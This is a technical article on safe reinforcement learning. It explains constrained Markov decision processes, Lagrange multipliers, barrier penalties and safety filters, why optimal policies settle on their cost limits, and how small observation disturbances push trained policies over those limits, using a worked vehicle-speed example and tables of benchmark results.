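# Optimization problems near safety limits in learned policies

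## How learned policies are given safety limits

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a score after each step for how well the task is going, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers use the method for robots, vehicles and data-centre cooling, and AI companies use it to fine-tune language models. In many of these settings, some aspect of the agent's behaviour must stay within limits regardless of the score. For example, a robot arm must not apply more torque than its motors can take, and a car must keep its distance from other cars. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch that builds such limits into training, operation, or both.

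Agents trained under a limit usually end up close to it, where several separate problems can arise, depending on how the designer specified the limit and what enforces it.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state of the environment, a probability for each available action. Today it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The reward is the score for a single step. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1, and then sum the results. R(π) is the expected value of this sum under the policy π.

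Policy gradient methods improve R by small steps in the parameters. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, give the standard form in two lines:

∇R = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A ]

θ ← θ + η ∇R

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s. The learning rate η sets the step size. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

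Cost is a number, separate from reward, that records unsafe behaviour at each step, such as a collision or the amount by which a joint overheats. An obvious way to use it is to subtract a multiple of it from the reward and train as before, but the multiple is hard to choose. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that there is no simple relation between the weight on a requirement and how well the finished policy meets it, so tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem. Setting a limit on cost avoids this difficulty because the designer can state directly how much cost is acceptable.

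The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought it to large neural-network policies. Write C(π) for the expected total cost of a policy, discounted in the same way as reward, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

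A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that satisfies every constraint is feasible. A constraint is active if the best feasible policy is exactly at the limit and a looser limit would allow more reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this formalism as the common standard for research on safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated test environments.

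The best policy may have to act partly at random. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that a mixture of actions can exactly meet a limit that a fixed choice would break. If a fast route has a risk score of 1, a slow route has a score of 0, and the average score may not exceed 0.3, the best policy takes the fast route with probability 0.3.

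### The multiplier as a price

A small example makes the rest of the mathematics easy to check by hand. A vehicle chooses one constant speed v and earns a reward of 10v − v². The reward rises with speed at first, but by less and less, because fuel use and wear increase. The safety cost is the speed itself, and its limit is 3. This limit lowers the best speed from 5 to 3 and the reward from 25 to 21.

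The usual way into such a problem is to replace the limit with a charge. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and the number λ is the multiplier. Since λd does not depend on the policy, maximising L for a fixed λ is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, r being the reward and c the cost. Kushwaha and colleagues read the multiplier as a price, and the speed example bears this out. There the Lagrangian is 10v − v² − λ(v − 3), which peaks at v = (10 − λ)/2. At a price of 2 the vehicle drives at 4, too fast. At a price of 6 it drives at 2, slower than it needs to. Only a price of 4 brings it to exactly 3, so the multiplier is 4.

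Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes a property of the multiplier λ in constrained optimisation, called complementary slackness: at the optimum, λ(C(π) − d) = 0. Either the policy uses its whole allowance or λ is zero. If the limit had been 6, the vehicle would still have chosen 5, and λ would have been 0 because the limit would not have affected the choice.

The multiplier also equals the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit loosens. With a multiplier of 4, raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 lifts the reward from 21 to 21.39, close to the predicted increase of 0.4. This prediction is accurate only for small changes. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 adds 3 to the reward, while a constant rate would add 4.

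Both facts require strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, which means that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. In the speed example, any speed below 3 does so. Strict feasibility keeps the multiplier λ finite. At the right λ, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than the optimal one. A strictly feasible policy that leaves room c under the limit has a Lagrangian equal to its own reward plus λc, so λ can be no larger than the optimal reward minus that policy's reward, divided by c. Driving at 2 earns 16 and leaves room 1, which gives a bound of (21 − 16)/1 = 5, above the true multiplier of 4. For general discounted problems, *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) gives the bound 1/((1 − γ)c). The bound goes to infinity as c shrinks towards zero.

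Strict feasibility also helps to guarantee that the Lagrange multiplier method finds the right answer. The method finds the highest value the Lagrangian can reach for each multiplier, then chooses the multiplier that makes this value smallest. The result is never below the true constrained optimum, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. For convex problems, strict feasibility makes the gap zero. Reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy, so multipliers were widely used without this guarantee until Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is still zero, given bounded rewards and strict feasibility.

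The proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these shares, and the set of achievable shares is convex. So for any two policies, a third can achieve any weighted average of their rewards and costs, using the same weights for both. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which is enough to show that the gap is zero.

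The theorem covers unrestricted policies, but a neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* notes that the gap is not zero in general once the policy has a fixed parametric form. But Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is small when the network can approximate any policy closely. Multiplier methods therefore have a sound, though approximate, basis for large networks.

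### Limits on averages and limits at every step

The constraint C(π) ≤ d limits the expected cost over many episodes, or complete runs of the task. A policy can satisfy it and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger objection that the formalism still permits rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs satisfies the constraint. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot bumping into boxes, but it is plainly unacceptable for a passenger car.

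The alternative is a limit that must hold at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of the constrained problem in which the cost of every transition must stay below a threshold. Its example is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is over a stable surface. Neither careful behavior earlier nor a low average cost makes up for a violation. Torque limits on robot arms and altitude corridors for drones must also hold at every step, since one breach can do irreversible damage.

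Many formulations lie between these two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven, including limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, limits on total cost that must hold in every run, and step-by-step limits that change over time, as speed limits do along a road. One useful relation in the survey is that the probability of at least one unsafe step in a run is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. An average limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore ensures that at most one run in a hundred contains any, while an average limit of 5 could be met even if every run contained some.

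How much it matters whether a limit applies on average or at every step depends on what the cost measures. Suppose the speed limit of 3 applies only to the average. The vehicle may then alternate between speeds of 1 and 5, earning rewards of 9 and 25, but their mean is 17, below the 21 it earns by holding a steady 3. Because the reward curve bends downwards, any variation around an average speed of 3 lowers the average reward by exactly the variance of the speed, so both limits lead to the same behaviour. If the cost is instead 1 for each step above 3 and 0 otherwise, with a limit of one such step in ten, the best policy drives at 3 for nine steps in ten and at 5 for the other, earning an average reward of 21.4.

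An every-step limit can be rewritten as a cumulative one. *FISAR* (2020) does this by counting each violation as 1 and requiring the total to be zero. A cumulative limit can't be rewritten as an every-step one, because nobody can divide the budget for a whole episode among its steps in advance. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* instead divides the budget during the run, setting a threshold for each action based on how much of the budget and how many steps remain.

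When the allowance is zero, no policy can satisfy the limit with room to spare, because costs of 0 and 1 cannot add up to less than zero. Strict feasibility therefore fails, and the argument that the multiplier stays finite no longer applies. This is one reason to enforce hard limits outside the learning objective.

### Three ways of enforcing a limit

The most common method is an adaptive multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy on the reward r − λc and updating the multiplier λ by the rule λ ← λ + α(C(π) − d), where α is a step size and λ may not fall below zero. The multiplier rises while the policy's cost C(π) is above the limit d and falls while it is below. The method needs little beyond ordinary reinforcement learning and an estimate of the current cost, which explains much of its popularity. Its weakness is that the limit is enforced only once the multiplier has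 settled. Liu and colleagues report that policies do not consistently satisfy the constraint during training and that the outcome depends on the multiplier's starting value and the learning rate. On a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, the multiplier method they tested finished under its cost limit but with the lowest reward of the methods compared. The updates can also make the policy's cost swing around the limit, a problem that *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) aims to reduce.

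A barrier penalty, by contrast, acts before the policy reaches the limit. Liu and colleagues add to the objective a multiple of the logarithm of the unused allowance, d − C(π), which falls towards minus infinity as the allowance runs out. This increasingly discourages a policy that starts inside the limit from crossing it, without a separate multiplier to update. The starting policy must be strictly inside the limit, because the logarithm is undefined at the limit or beyond it. A designer can weaken the penalty so that it interferes less with the reward, but as *CSPO* (2026) notes, this makes gradients steeper near the boundary.

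The third method leaves the objective unchanged and adds a safety filter to the policy. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines this as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and changes its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The filter uses a safe set, which contains states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe indefinitely. The least restrictive filter overrides an action only if it would immediately take the system out of the largest such set. Oh and colleagues proved that an agent trained with a perfect filter of this kind can in the long run do as well as the best safe policy.

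Perfect filters are difficult to build because the largest safe set is hard to compute for a complicated machine. Safe sets that are too small are easy to find but not very useful. For example, a robot that never moves avoids collisions but cannot do its work. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

### Three boundaries

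A multiplier or a barrier acts on a policy's average cost during training, while a filter acts on single actions in particular states. "The limit" can therefore mean three different boundaries, which discussions of safe reinforcement learning often conflate.

The first is the set of all policies whose average cost exactly equals the limit, C(π) = d. It is a surface in policy space, where each point is one complete policy. In the speed example, it is the single point v = 3. Only a change to the policy can cross this surface, because a fixed policy stays at one point in the space whatever happens to the machine it controls.

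The safe set is a region of state space, and its edge usually comes before the point where failure begins. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone has broken no rule yet, but it is already outside the safe set. An action that seems to violate nothing now can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The same problem arises in the speed example if the limit drops from 6 to 3 at a sign and the vehicle can slow by at most 1 unit per step. One step before the sign, the safe set ends at a speed of 4, so a vehicle doing 5 is within the posted limit but certain to break the next one.

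The edge of the permitted actions lies in action space and moves as the state changes. Oh and colleagues define an action as safe in a given state if every possible next state is still in the safe set. If the action is a change in the vehicle's speed and the limit is 3 throughout, the vehicle may add up to 1 at speed 2, up to 0.1 at speed 2.9, and nothing at speed 3. The edge of the safe set therefore determines the edge of the permitted actions. The average-cost surface is not tied to either edge, so a policy can be exactly at its average limit while the vehicle is currently far from any danger.

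Each difficulty arises mainly at one of these boundaries, so a fix for one may not help with another. For example, a steadier multiplier will not stop a controller from jittering during operation, because the multiplier is used only in training.

| Problem | What happens | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-hugging | The policy settles at or very near a limit | Mainly the average-cost surface; also the edge of the safe set, where reward pulls the system towards it |
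| Threshold exploitation | The policy gains reward from the way a limit is measured or averaged, so that true risk exceeds what the limit was meant to allow | Average-cost surface |
| Ill-conditioning | Curvature differs so much between directions that no single step size suits them all | Average-cost surface, approached from inside under a barrier penalty |
| Exploding gradients | The training signal grows so large that one update can throw the policy far off | Average-cost surface, approached from inside under a barrier penalty |
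| Vanishing gradients | A filter maps many unsafe actions to one safe action (action aliasing), and the learner can no longer tell them apart | Edge of the permitted actions |
| Multiplier oscillation | Training swings between violation and excessive caution from one update to the next | Average-cost surface, crossed repeatedly |
| Chattering | The control signal switches rapidly while the system is running | Edge of the safe set |

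## Why the best permitted policy usually sits on its limit

A policy hugs a boundary if its expected cost C(π) is at the limit d or slightly above or below it. In the speed example, the best policy drives at exactly 3 because the limit is 3. This result follows from the constrained problem itself whenever the limit rules out a policy with higher reward, so it can occur even if the training method has no flaws.

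### The mixing argument

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no feasible policy earns more than the best one. A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy. In the speed example, every speed between 3 and 7 is tempting.

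Suppose that the best feasible policy in a tempting problem had slack, meaning that its cost was below the limit. Call it the cautious policy, and pick any tempting policy to go with it. Before each episode, toss a biased coin, then follow the tempting policy with probability α and the cautious one otherwise. Reward and cost are both averages over episodes, so the mixture's reward and cost are weighted averages of the two policies' figures. Choosing

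α = (d − C(cautious)) / (C(tempting) − C(cautious))

makes the mixture's cost exactly d, so the mixture is feasible. It also earns more than the cautious policy, because some of the weight now falls on a policy with a higher reward. The cautious policy was therefore not the best after all, and the same goes for any other policy with slack.

In the speed example, with a cautious speed of 2 and a tempting speed of 5, α is 1/3, the average speed is 3, and the reward rises from 16 to 19. A steady speed of 3 gives a reward of 21, so the mixture isn't optimal. The argument shows only that a policy with slack can't be optimal.

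Lemma 2 of the paper states that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, though the cost of any single episode may be far higher or lower. The lemma also requires a larger class of policies, whose actions can depend on a random marker drawn at the start of the episode and kept until the end. An ordinary policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot use a marker drawn earlier.

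The conclusion can fail in a smaller class of policies. Suppose the vehicle has three gears, for speeds of 1, 2.5 and 5, and must always use the same one. Its best permitted speed is 2.5, which earns a reward of 18.75 and leaves half a unit of the allowance unused. If the vehicle may instead choose a gear at random for each episode, with a one-in-five chance of the top gear and the middle gear otherwise, its average speed rises to the limit of 3 and its average reward to 20.

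Liu, Guo and colleagues remark that most environments do not need the enlarged class, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set. But connectedness only guarantees that some policy has a cost of exactly d, not that this policy is the best one.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a firmer result in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They show, without using a marker, that the optimum lies on the limit for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their proof averages state-action shares, as the zero-gap proof of Paternain and colleagues does, so an ordinary policy that randomises at each step can replace the coin toss. They extend the result only to neural networks that can match the best reward of the unrestricted class.

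None of this applies directly to a limit that must hold at every step. A mixture that follows a forbidden policy in one episode out of three would break such a limit in some episodes. Under an every-step limit, a policy ends up near the edge only if reward rises towards the edge, as it does with speed.

### Policies that stop short or go past

The argument applies only when there is a tempting policy, and some problems have none, such as the speed example with a limit of 6. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports what looks like such a case. On one version of a simulated ant robot with a cost limit of 25, the cost never exceeded the limit during training, and the penalty weight stayed at zero. The same limit did affect training on a simulated cheetah, where the cost exceeded 25 and the penalty weight rose until the cost came back down.

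A barrier penalty keeps the policy off the limit even when exceeding the limit would raise the reward. In the speed example, we can add w·log(3 − v) to the reward, where w sets the strength of the barrier. With w = 1, the best speed is about 2.78 and the reward is 20.05. With w = 0.1, they are about 2.98 and 20.90. The gap between the best speed and the limit is roughly w divided by the multiplier of 4, so it shrinks as the barrier weakens but stays above zero for any positive w. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, count this loss of reward among the drawbacks of barrier methods.

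A fixed multiplier can stay too low or too high, like the values of 2 and 6 in the speed example, because nothing corrects it.

Some algorithms also stop well inside the limit in practice. Fan and colleagues found this for both methods they compared with their own on a simulated navigation task. The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, reports results on four tasks. PPOLag, which combines an adaptive multiplier with the common policy gradient method PPO, earned high rewards, but its cost fluctuated across the limit. P3O had lower costs and slightly lower rewards. However, in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, P3O exceeded the limit in several environments.

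### Where trained policies end up

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured how close multiplier methods come to the limit on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated safety tasks. In four of them, a simple robot moves around a plane and must avoid certain areas or objects. In the other four, a legged robot runs as fast as it can under a speed constraint.

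They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, to map the frontier: the most reward obtainable at each level of cost. They then set two cost limits per task and compared three methods at each:

- a fixed multiplier, chosen from the map to suit that limit
- an adaptive multiplier with the standard update, a gradient rule
- a PID multiplier, which in their set-up responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated one.

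Each setting had ten random seeds and each run lasted 35 million steps, for a total of 2,480 runs. The table gives the mean cost over the last 5% of training. The limits are 10 and 25 for the first four tasks, and 25 and 400 for the rest.

| Task | Fixed, lower limit | Gradient, lower limit | PID, lower limit | Fixed, higher limit | Gradient, higher limit | PID, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
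| Circle (10; 25) | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal (10; 25) | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button (10; 25) | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push (10; 25) | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| Hopper (25; 400) | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 428.9 | 357.8 | 347.5 |
| Walker2d (25; 400) | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 410.2 | 381.7 | 417.8 |
| HalfCheetah (25; 400) | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 | 283.8 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
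| Ant (25; 400) | 0.5 | 27.8 | 18.6 | 506.3 | 323.5 | 376.7 |

The gradient rule clearly kept the final cost near the limit. The cost was between 78% and 111% of the limit in all 16 settings, and within 10% of it in half of them. It ended above the limit four times. With the PID multiplier, the final cost ranged from 41% to 275% of the limit and ended above it seven times. With the fixed multiplier, it also ended above the limit seven times, but this method also produced by far the lowest costs, down to 2% of the limit on Ant, even though the multiplier was set to the right value according to the map.

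The update rule explains much of the difference. A gradient-updated multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier has fallen to zero and the cost is below the limit. So the rule keeps pushing a policy back towards the limit when it drifts away, which a fixed multiplier doesn't do.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's mean cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds, so a method with an acceptable mean can still produce runs that break the limit. The PID results come from a single choice of settings, so they are weak evidence about PID control in general. In *HASARD*, a PID multiplier met the constraints consistently and usually outperformed the other methods.

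How much reward a policy can gain by incurring more cost depends on the slope of the frontier. On Goal with a limit of 10, the PID multiplier broke the limit with a cost of 27.5 and earned a reward of 22.3, more than three times the 6.6 that the gradient rule earned at a cost of 9.1. On Circle, the gradient rule earned 42.4 under a limit of 10 and 41.8 under a limit of 25, so raising the limit did not increase its reward.

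The slope can also change within a task. Spoor and colleagues found that the Circle frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, while the Button frontier has much the same slope throughout. The Hopper frontier is steep up to about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again. The final steepening probably reflects imperfect training or the smoothing of noisy results more than the task itself, because the frontier over unrestricted policies cannot get steeper as the limit loosens.

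In all eight tasks, the fixed multiplier chosen for the tighter limit was higher, as expected if the multiplier measures how much reward a slightly looser limit would add. On the Goal task, it was 4.67 at a limit of 10 and 2.31 at a limit of 25.

### Moving the limit

If the limit determines where policies settle, changing the limit should change their cost. With adaptive multipliers, it often does. Stooke and colleagues treated the limit as a setpoint, the value a controller is designed to maintain, and ran the same robot task with limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Their controller needs a term that adds up past violations, because without it a small violation could persist indefinitely. In *HASARD*, PPOLag's cost stayed close to each limit the researchers tried, and tighter limits gave lower rewards.

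A similar pattern appears in a method that has no multiplier to adjust. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy on recorded data and gives it a target cost as an input, so users can change the target without retraining. The actual cost rose with the target and stayed below it. Once the target exceeded the highest cost in the training data, the actual cost levelled off.

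In other experiments, changing the limit barely affected the cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 on a simulated racing task and had average final costs of 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5. Two of the three settings had only one run each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but every run finished over its limit. *OmniPiano* (2026), in which simulated robot hands play the piano under a limit on actuator power, tested limits from 4.32 to 144. Both of its algorithms finished above the strictest limit after 5 million steps. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some methods that learn from recorded data had higher costs under stricter limits.

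Training failed to enforce the limit on these policies, which is different from a policy learning to stay close to it. A designer who sees a cost above the limit should check which has happened. A simple test is to change the limit and retrain, since the cost will move with the limit only if the policy is responding to it.

### What an average limit permits

A policy can sit exactly on an average limit and still exceed it in a large share of episodes. If the limit is 25 and episode costs vary symmetrically around a mean of 25, half of all episodes exceed the limit. If most episodes have low costs and a few have very high costs, a smaller share exceeds the limit, but those episodes can be far above it.

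Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often episodes exceeded a cost limit of 15 on three simulated navigation tasks. PPO with an adaptive multiplier kept the mean cost close to 15, but about 35% of episodes exceeded the limit. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports similar figures for a simulated car with a limit of 25. Two versions that constrained the mean cost exceeded the limit in 35% and 44% of episodes, and the cost of those episodes averaged about 47 and 53. Constraining a utility of the cost instead cut those shares to 13% and 1%, but also lowered the reward from 12.0 to 11.3 and from 13.5 to 10.6, respectively.

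A method with a lower mean cost can still have higher costs in its worst episodes. On another car task, *Saute RL* (2022) found that a standard multiplier method had a mean cost of 16.7, and the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 64. A PID multiplier had a lower mean, 13.7, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83.

Designers can limit the tail directly. Jung and colleagues constrain the probability that an episode goes over the limit, with targets of 10% and 20%, and their policies end up close to those targets. So even when the designer chooses a better measure of risk, the policy still settles on its limit. The change helps only because the new limit is closer to what the designer cares about.

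### Is hugging a fault?

Fan and colleagues regard a policy whose cost is below the limit as giving up reward, and they judge policies by how close their cost is to the limit. Each update in their algorithm has two parts. The first follows the reward gradient after removing the component that would change the cost. The second raises the cost if it is below the limit and lowers it if it is above, in proportion to the distance.

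Near the limit, using up a little slack (the gap between a policy's cost and the limit) raises reward in proportion to how closely the reward and cost gradients align. For example, at a speed of 2, reward rises by 6 per unit of speed. Raising speed by 0.5, which closes half the gap to the limit, should therefore add about 3, and the actual gain is 2.75. Where the two gradients do not align, using up slack brings no such gain.

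This view assumes that safety saturates, meaning that once a policy meets the threshold, cutting its cost further makes it no safer. Spoor and colleagues trace this assumption to Ray, Achiam and Amodei. If it holds, a cost of 24 under a limit of 25 is just as acceptable as a cost of 10, and the extra reward comes with no loss of safety. A policy that sits on the limit is then the correct solution to the problem as stated, and a designer who dislikes that solution should change the limit.

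The boundary is worth seeking only when the limit is active. With a speed limit of 6, an update that always moved the vehicle's speed towards the limit would raise it from 5 to 6 and lower the reward from 25 to 24.

The more serious objection is that staying further below the limit often makes a policy safer, because the limit is a proxy for something else. A vehicle's crash risk, for example, rises with speed even below the posted limit. The constrained problem assigns no value to this extra safety, so training reduces the margin whenever doing so increases reward, even slightly.

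Estimation error also matters more at the limit. Training compares the limit with an estimate of expected cost, since nobody can observe the true value. A policy with plenty of slack stays within the limit despite a small underestimate, but if the estimated cost is exactly at the limit, any underestimate means the true cost is over it.

The same is true of changes in the surroundings after training. If a tailwind adds 0.2 to the vehicle's speed, a vehicle set to drive at 3 breaks the limit, while one set to drive at 2.75 does not. Liu, Guo and colleagues conclude from Lemma 2 that an optimal policy is vulnerable because it sits on the boundary, and that small deliberate changes to its observations can make it unsafe.

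In all three situations the optimiser has worked correctly, and the problem is the number it was given. As Stooke and colleagues note, a constraint may already include a safety margin. If the true speed limit is 3 and the designer trains with a limit of 2.75, the vehicle will drive at exactly 2.75. Its reward will be 19.94 instead of 21, but it will stay 0.25 below the true limit.

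## How small disturbances push a policy over its limit

If a policy's expected cost is exactly at its limit, any error that raises the cost puts the policy over. Whether errors that lower the cost cancel these out depends on how the designer measures cost.

Suppose the vehicle in the speed example aims for 3, but a faulty speedometer makes it drive at 2.8 or 3.2 with equal probability at each step. If the cost is the speed itself, the average is still 3 and the vehicle meets its average limit. If the cost is 1 for each step above 3, half of all steps incur it on average, five times the allowed rate if the limit is one step in ten. A vehicle aiming for 2.75 would never go above 2.95, so it would incur none of this second cost.

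A constant error is worse than a random one. Under the same counting cost, a vehicle that holds a speed of 2.95 has zero cost. If its speedometer reads 0.1 too low, it drives at 3.05 and every step adds to the cost, while its reward rises from 20.80 to 21.20.

### Policies that observe slightly wrong numbers

Liu, Guo and colleagues made the first formal study of this weakness in policies trained under a cost limit. Earlier work on altered observations had looked mainly at how far the reward falls. The new study used a simulated car, drone and ant-like robot on two tasks. In Run, a robot earns reward for covering ground quickly, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step over a speed limit and 1 for each step outside the track. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside that area. The policies were trained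 with PPO and a PID multiplier, under a cost limit of 5 per episode of 100 to 300 steps.

They then altered what each trained policy observed, without changing the policy or the robot. Each observed number could shift by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. One disturbance was random noise within that range. Another, the cost-raising adversary, picked the altered observation at each step that would lead the policy to the action with the highest predicted cost. The reward-raising adversary did the same for predicted reward. The table gives averages over five training seeds, with 50 episodes each.

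| Task | Cost, undisturbed | Cost, random noise | Cost, cost-raising adversary | Cost, reward-raising adversary | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, reward-raising adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 | 296 |
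| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 | 232 |

Both adversaries drove every policy far over the limit. A Car-Run episode has 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means a violation on about nine steps in ten. Random noise alone pushed four of the six policies over the limit, though it hardly affected the ant.

The weakness also appeared in policies trained with FOCOPS and CVPO, two methods that update the policy differently from PPO. On Car-Run, the cost-raising adversary increased the cost from almost zero to 27 for the FOCOPS policy and to 23 for the CVPO policy.

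### Why more reward can mean less safety

The reward-raising adversary does not use the cost, yet it did at least as much damage as the cost-raising adversary in five of the six tasks. A policy acting on altered observations is still a policy, so if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy, it must break the limit, which makes it a tempting policy. In the speed example, any disturbance that raises the reward above 21 makes the policy break the limit.

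This proof applies only when the policy is already optimal and the adversary has enough range to raise its reward. If the policy is not optimal, an adversary could, for example, push a vehicle's speed from 2 to 2.5, raising its reward by 2.75, without exceeding the safety limit.

Operators also get little warning of such a disturbance. They can usually monitor speed or progress continuously, but a safety signal such as a collision may not appear until the moment of failure. Operators also tend to set a minimum for acceptable performance but no maximum. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that a vehicle that arrives early probably won't look faulty, as a late one would.

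Their results support this in four tasks, where reward rose along with cost. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, however, reward fell sharply enough for anyone watching it to notice.

Disturbances that lower reward were fairly harmless. When the researchers chose observations to minimise reward, the Car-Run policy's reward fell from 561 to 497 and its cost was zero. An older adversary, which changes the policy's actions as much as possible, cut the reward to 501 with a cost of 0.04. A robustness test that measured only lost reward would therefore have missed the dangerous case.

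### Which boundary the policies were near

By Lemma 2, the optimal policy's cost is exactly at its limit, but the Car-Run policy had an undisturbed cost of 0.16 against a limit of 5, leaving 97% of its allowance unused.

The nearby boundary was probably the speed limit, which lies in state space. Reward in this task is mostly distance covered, so the disturbed car was about 11% faster than the undisturbed one. If most of the disturbed car's cost came from speeding, as the extra reward suggests, it was over the limit on most steps. In that case, the undisturbed car must already have been driving within about 10% of the limit.

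The unused allowance gave no protection because the cost counts the steps on which the car exceeds the speed limit. A slightly higher speed takes the car over the limit on nearly every step, which uses up an allowance of five almost at once. Deliberately using the rest of the allowance would have added less than 2 to a reward of 561, because the disturbed car earned about 0.35 extra reward per unit of cost.

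In Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle, by contrast, the policies also had little slack on average cost, because their undisturbed costs of about 4.5 were close to the limit of 5. A designer assessing how fragile a policy is should therefore look at both the gap between average cost and the cost limit and the gap between typical states and the point where cost begins.

### What limits the damage

Liu, Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the harm. For a single altered observation,

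extra cost ≤ 2Lε (p·c_max + γ·c_max / (1 − γ)).

Here ε is the size of the disturbance, and L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as its observation changes, so a smooth policy has a small L. The constant c_max is the largest possible cost of one step, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The disturbance can shift the action probabilities by at most Lε. The term in brackets is the most cost that a shift can add, on the current step and later ones.

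If every observation in an episode may be altered, the bound becomes

C(disturbed policy) ≤ d + 2Lε·c_max (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) (p_max + γ/(1 − γ)),

where p_max is the largest value of p in any state. When ε or L is zero, the extra cost disappears and only the limit d remains.

The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose to use for choosing a margin. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the last bracket p_max + 199. Moving the policy from the edge of danger (p_max = 1) to complete safety for the next step (p_max = 0) lowers that bracket by only half a percent. The bound also exceeds the highest cost any policy could incur once Lε is a little over 0.001.

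### Training against disturbances

As a remedy, Liu, Guo and colleagues propose letting the adversary alter observations during training and applying the cost limit to the disturbed policy. They widen the permitted range gradually, because a strong adversary at the start can stop the learner from exploring.

Training against the cost-raising adversary worked almost perfectly on Car-Run, where the resulting policy had a cost of at most 0.02 under either adversary. Its undisturbed reward was 506, down from 561. Under disturbance its reward was about 550, so the adversary could still speed the car up by about 9%, but from a lower starting speed. The training seems to have worked largely by making the policy keep a margin below the limit.

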